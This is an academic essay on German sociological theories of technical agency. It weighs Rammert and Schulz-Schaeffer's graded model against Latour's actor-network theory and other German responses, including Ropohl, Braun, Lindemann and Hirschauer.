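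Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also only sketch the degrees of agency, and they call their remarks on them cursory and in need of further work. They give no unit and no procedure for assigning a degree, so a researcher can rank two brakes with some confidence but cannot say how much more agency a pilot has than an autopilot. A rough ranking is enough for many case studies. But they also hope the model will help distribute responsibility more finely after accidents, and a court dividing damages would want more than a ranking.

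### The model since 2019

Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert (2019) returned to the model after seventeen years in *Technik, Handeln und Praxis. Das Konzept gradualisierten Handelns revisited*. They kept the three levels and re-examined each one. They added an account of distributed action as a socio-material practice, which people and things carry out together, and discussed how technology becomes institutionalised in it, for example when a device embodies a typical action or the results of past history. This continues the 2002 argument about how ascriptions become fixed as conventions, but shifts attention from the grade of a single piece of behaviour to the arrangements that give it an established place.

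In *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, Rammert (2025) presents what his publisher, Springer, calls a "post-ANT" (post-actor-network theory) research programme. He asks how autonomy and control are both "distributed and attributed", so he continues to treat agency as both what things do and what people ascribe to them. His case studies of computers and AI cover expert systems, multi-agent systems, video surveillance, air traffic control and self-driving cars. Springer does not list chatbots based on large language models among the cases.

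Rammert had already used most of these systems as examples in 2002 or 2008, but he has had to change his view of driverless cars as the technology has changed. In 2002 he and Schulz-Schaeffer wrote that engineers were testing them only as an experiment, and that the future of automatic driving lay in adapting it to a human driver.

Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, also grades agency, but uses five levels instead of three and relates them to present-day AI. Schrape stresses that ideas of what counts as intelligent technology keep changing with society. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer made a similar point about agency in 2002, and in their view a machine's level of agency can change even if the machine stays the same.

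## Rammert's answer compared with other German responses

If a machine's level of agency can change while the machine stays the same, its equipment alone cannot determine whether it counts as an actor. German sociologists have suggested that this might depend on the pressure a device puts on people, its function in a larger system, its ties to other things, or the way people treat it. Some of these suggestions are older than actor-network theory.

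### What German sociology already had

Hans Linde argued from the early 1970s that artefacts are social facts in Émile Durkheim's sense, meaning that they exist outside individuals and constrain them. Braun (2000), in *Soziologie der Hybriden*, a working paper from Rammert's own series, takes compulsion to be Linde's criterion, so that a device matters because it makes people do things, whatever they say about it. Braun finds much the same idea in Latour, whose speed bump and "Berlin key", which makes tenants lock the front door behind them, constrain people from outside as Durkheim thought morality did. In Braun's view, Latour goes beyond Linde only because he attributes the action to the connection between person and thing. Rammert differs from Linde because compulsion is an effect, which by itself puts a device on the lowest of Rammert's three levels and cannot distinguish a speed bump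 from a robot.

In a 1989 article, Bernward Joerges compared the technical norms built into equipment with social norms, and he thought of technology as acting along with its users. But in a 1996 remark that Braun quotes, he saw no reason to credit computers with agency any differently from clocks or sailing boats. Like Latour, Joerges sets no threshold separating advanced technologies from simple ones, though he uses the comparison to play down the computer, while Latour uses the door-closer to emphasize the role of simple things.

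Günter Ropohl, an engineer and philosopher, had the most systematic theory. The Tavistock Institute in London had already studied how to fit the technical and social sides of a workplace together. In 1979 Ropohl generalised this into a formal model of "sociotechnical systems", in which people and technical systems combine into one unit that acts. In this model, a machine belongs to the actor if it takes over a function that a person would otherwise perform. Ropohl had attributed action to people and machines together well before Rammert did, and independently of Latour.

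### Rammert between Ropohl and Latour

In *Technik als verteilte Aktion*, a lecture to a conference at Cottbus, Rammert (2002) explains why he was satisfied with neither Ropohl nor Latour. He objects that Ropohl's model adds subsystems together when it should follow their interaction. He also objects that it treats machines as substitutes for people within a fixed division of functions, and so leaves out delegation and forms of coordination that the parts partly organise for themselves. "Delegation" is Latour's word, so Rammert is drawing on Latour to criticise Ropohl.

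Rammert's example comes from a newspaper report of April 2002 about European aircraft builders. They had stopped treating a fighter as a self-contained machine made up of engine, navigation and other subsystems, and now saw it as one element in a network of satellites, aircraft and ground stations. Rammert concludes that the systems in such a network are of different kinds and need constant translation and coordination, whereas the parts of the old fighter had fixed tasks. He also concludes that designers have to distribute activities among people, devices and programs from the start, rather than finish the technical system first and fit the crew in afterwards.

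He contrasts this with the chain of command on a ship, where every order comes down from the captain. His counterexample comes from the American cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, who studied a warship whose navigation system failed. In Rammert's summary, the crew found by trial and error a new way to work out their position, without a plan or a division of functions set in advance.

The warship example supports the objection to Ropohl quite well, because a diagram of functions drawn up beforehand would have missed what the crew did. It gives less support to the idea that machines share in action, since the people on board improvised and the machine only broke down. For evidence about machines, Rammert relies on football-playing robots that pass to each other instead of heading for the goal alone, and on software agents that stop cooperating with partners that have proved unreliable. These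 robots and agents do vary their behaviour towards one another. Rammert also expects distributed systems to be more robust than rigid ones, and perhaps safer, but he reports no comparison of accident rates.

Rammert also has two objections to Latour. The first, which he repeated in 2008, is that the semiotic definition of an actant hides observable differences between agents. The second is that actor-network theory covers only the structure of ties and enrolments, and not the interactions that produce and change them. This goes too far, because the researchers in Callon's study moved their collectors in response to where the larvae settled, which is the kind of interaction Rammert says is missing. Callon does lack a way to say that the researchers and the larvae responded differently, which is a case of Rammert's first objection.

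For that first objection Rammert refers to a 1998 essay by Schulz-Schaeffer. This is not independent support, since Schulz-Schaeffer was about to publish the graded model with him and has the same criterion. But Schulz-Schaeffer's own work adds an account of technology as a resource for action, a term he borrowed from Giddens. He described it this way around the time of his book *Sozialtheorie der Technik* (Social Theory of Technology, 2000), on which the two rely for their charge of forced results. People can count on a device to produce an effect without knowing how it does so. This explains why technology matters to sociologists without turning it into an actor, and it applies to the door-closer as well as the robot. In 2008 Schulz-Schaeffer returned to Latour and distinguished four conceptions in his work of how technology takes effect in society. Anyone who objects to "Latour's concept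 of agency" therefore has to say which part of Latour's work they mean. Rammert dismisses Latour in one paragraph of his lecture without specifying this.

### When the network decides

Schulz-Schaeffer's essay appeared in *Bruno Latours Kollektive*, a collection on Latour edited by Kneer, Schroer and Schüttpelz (2008). Their foreword clearly states the answer that German critics were arguing with, which is that the capacity to act is not a fixed feature of people or of things. On this view, actants get their properties from their associations with one another, and those properties change whenever the arrangement changes. The editors describe the contributions as the start of controversies that others would have to continue, and say that Latour's attack on the sociological concept of society had proved the most explosive topic in Germany.

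Two years earlier Voss and Peuker (2006), in *Verschwindet die Natur?*, had brought actor-network theory to German environmental sociology. They present it as a third way between the view that environmental problems simply exist and the view that people create them merely by talking about them. The argument that the network determines what things can do comes from the laboratory. A scientific claim holds because researchers have rebuilt other places, mainly other laboratories, so that it can be confirmed there, and because the things themselves go along with it. On this account, nobody can say what a microbe or a scallop can do before it enters the network.

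Voss and Peuker also report a difficulty that the theory's own proponents noticed. Early studies had a central figure, usually a scientist, who built the network and then spoke for everything in it. Later versions dropped this figure because including it credited one actant with most of the work. Burri (2008), in *Soziotechnische Rationalität*, makes a similar point about the scallops in Callon's study. Callon describes what they do but never tells the story from their side, so in her view the study remains centred on people. He seems to have taken the point in good humour, since at a 2002 conference in the United States he staged an ironic conversation between himself and the scallops.

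Rammert disagrees with this position because he wants to compare contributions within the network, which requires entities to have some properties that an observer can check separately. But the network criterion applies to more kinds of entities than his does. The 2006 volume has chapters on wolves and organic milk. Rammert has said that his levels could also grade animal behaviour, but nearly all his examples are machines and programs, and it is hard to see how the levels would apply to milk.

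### When other people decide

Another group of answers goes back to the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that society consists of communications. In his theory, an event becomes an action when communication attributes it to somebody. Whether a thing counts as an actor then depends on whether people address it and hold it accountable as one.

Braun applies this to machines. He credits actor-network theory with showing that sociologists need not reserve action for people, but he rejects what Latour calls a variable ontology, in which things move between the pole of nature and the pole of society. For example, if a door-closer is so stiff that people in wheelchairs cannot get in, Latour could treat it as something close to a subject, and as an object again once a mechanic has removed it. Braun argues that people move it from one pole to the other. They may blame the mechanism, or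 they may extend the chain to the building's owners and blame them for using the door to discriminate. After accidents with complex technology, journalists and politicians have the same argument over whether a person or a machine failed.

Braun treats symmetry as something that engineers and users create and break again, not as a fact about the world or a rule that researchers must follow. He defines a "hybrid" as something whose standing as an actor is always open to negotiation. Children treated the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet of the 1990s, as a partner, but their teachers did not. A user who talks politely to a computer can go back to treating it as a box at any time and nobody will object, whereas treating a colleague as a box has consequences.

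That last contrast is the best thing in Braun's paper, because it gives a difference between people and machines that a researcher can observe without settling what either is. It also shows how he differs from Rammert. Braun thinks sociologists need not argue over whether artefacts act, while Rammert wants to find out how much they do. In practice the two are closer, because Braun explains why people personalise some technologies and not others by pointing to behaviour that is neither random nor mechanically repetitive and that can surprise the user. This is roughly Rammert's second level, the ability to behave otherwise. Whether a device counts as an actor still depends on what people attribute to it, but its behaviour has a considerable influence on what they attribute.

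Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer had tied ascribed and observed agency together by treating properties as settled ascriptions, and Burri reads this as an attempt to get beyond the split between them. In her reading, this replaces the question of whether machines can act with the question of which technologies people treat as fellow actors, under what conditions, and with what success. This makes Rammert's position seem very close to Braun's. Rammert is less patient with Luhmann's followers on technology, and complains in the Cottbus lecture that their notion of "structural coupling" between technical and social systems is not very specific.

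Both Braun and Rammert are open to an objection from the other side. In *Gehaltvolle Intentionalität*, Isenböck accepts that people attribute intentions, but asks about the intentions of those who do the attributing. He draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom. If we say that someone knows rain will make her wet and does not want to get wet, we give her a reason to take shelter. If she then stays outside, we can say that she is not doing what she ought to do, given what she knows and wants. This "ought" comes from a community whose members hold one another to reasons, mostly without spelling out the rules, and we could never derive it from watching her movements. Isenböck concludes that attributed intentionality derives from the intentionality of this community and cannot be understood without it.

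This challenges Rammert's claim that BDI agents can act intentionally, which he defends in the Cottbus lecture by noting that programmers wrote intentional words into the agents' algorithms. Isenböck could agree and still say that the words mean something only because the programmers already knew how to use them. But this only shows that the agents got their vocabulary from people, as children do. Isenböck leaves open what sort of thing people may treat as an intentional partner, so he would need a further argument to show that a machine could never join the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

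### Lindemann's other scale

Gesa Lindemann also grades actors, but by a different measure. She starts from a puzzle raised by the sociologist Thomas Luckmann, which is that some societies have counted plants or spirits as beings people can deal with socially. In one of his examples, as Isenböck reports it, people believe that yams intend to wander about at night. Luckmann explained this by people's tendency to project their own living bodies onto other things, and concluded that the limits of the social world vary between societies.

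Lindemann draws on the philosopher Helmuth Plessner to find those limits. In Plessner's account, a stone merely has an edge, while an animal relates to its surroundings from a centre of its own. A human being also relates to that relation, and so can expect others to have expectations. Lindemann treats this last ability as the mark of a social actor but does not tie it to the human species. Deciding who has it requires interpretation and a third party, because two beings alone could not distinguish a valid interpretation of each other from a private one. She studied such decisions in intensive care, where doctors must determine whether a patient on a ventilator is still alive.

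Lindemann's scale and Rammert's can rank a patient and a machine in opposite order. An unconscious patient does almost nothing that would count on Rammert's level of contingency, while a ventilator may adjust itself from breath to breath, so the ventilator ranks higher when judged by behaviour in the situation. Lindemann asks whether the people at the bedside have grounds to treat either of them as a being with a relation to its surroundings, and the patient has a claim to this that the ventilator lacks. Rammert can fairly reply that he is grading contributions to an action, not anyone's worth. But then we cannot use his levels to decide who belongs to the social world, which is part of what people usually want to know when they ask whether a machine is an actor.

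### Participants instead of contributors

Stefan Hirschauer thinks it is a mistake to start by searching for bearers of action. According to Burri's account of his 2004 argument, theorists of action assume that somebody or something has to set an action going, and they look for its origin. Actor-network theorists did the same when they traced a device's agency to its design, which put invention in the place of intention. Hirschauer prefers to start from practices, which are always already under way, and to treat bodies and things that take part in them as "material participants", without having to work out each one's share in the action.

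The criticism applies to Rammert's question of who flies the tourists to Tenerife, which is a search for contributors. It applies less well to his use of Mead, because there the meaning of an act depends on what follows it, not on where it began.

Krummheuer, in *Technical Agency in Practice*, takes the idea furthest. She analyses encounters between people and technical artefacts turn by turn, and argues that an artefact's agency comes about only in social interaction. Users draw on their experience of what a device lets them do, and its role develops during the exchange. Rammert would accept the method, but her conclusion implies that a multi-agent system has no agency while it runs without users. He devotes a good part of the Cottbus lecture to interaction among the programs in such systems.

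### A "post-ANT" programme

Rammert never fully adopted actor-network theory, although Springer's label for his 2025 book, "post-ANT", could suggest that he has only recently left it behind. In the November 2006 preface to the first edition of his collected essays, he already wrote that pragmatism pointed beyond both social constructivism and actor-network theory. In the second edition, *Technik – Handeln – Wissen*, Rammert (2016) calls Latour's methodology a "sparring partner".

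Despite the new label, the book also appears to be a revised version of an older one. The bookseller Osiander gives *Technik – Handeln – Wissen* as the original title of Rammert's English volume, which came out in August 2025, although parts on concepts and case studies have replaced the part on knowledge. Rammert (2024) had already compared using technology with using language in *Doing Things with Words and Things*, again on the basis of distributed agency. The label could also cause confusion, because Voss and Peuker use the similar phrase "ANT and after" for later work by the theory's own proponents, such as John Law. Rammert comes after actor-network theory as a critic who built on older American ideas.

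It is harder to say how far others have followed him. Rammert himself reported in 2016 that scholars of media and theatre, computer scientists and robot designers had taken up his ideas, and that the ideas had been used in publications of the German academy of engineering and in a federal funding programme on human-technology interaction. This shows that the idea of distributed agency spread to other fields, but not that anyone there graded a machine by the three levels. Among sociologists, Burri credits the model with describing the shares of people and technology more precisely, but builds her own concepts on Pierre Bourdieu's theory of practice. Schrape keeps the idea of grades but changes their number.

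In *Die Materialität des Sozialen*, a 2017 study of Latour, Laux lists German and international theories that now pay attention to material things. The list includes Lindemann, practice theory and newer versions of systems theory, but not Rammert. Laux also defends Latour against the usual complaint that he blurs the difference between people and things. He argues that the essay on the door-closer was meant only to point out that hardly any present-day practice would work without artefacts. Rammert could accept that claim, but he objects to the vocabulary Latour used to make it.
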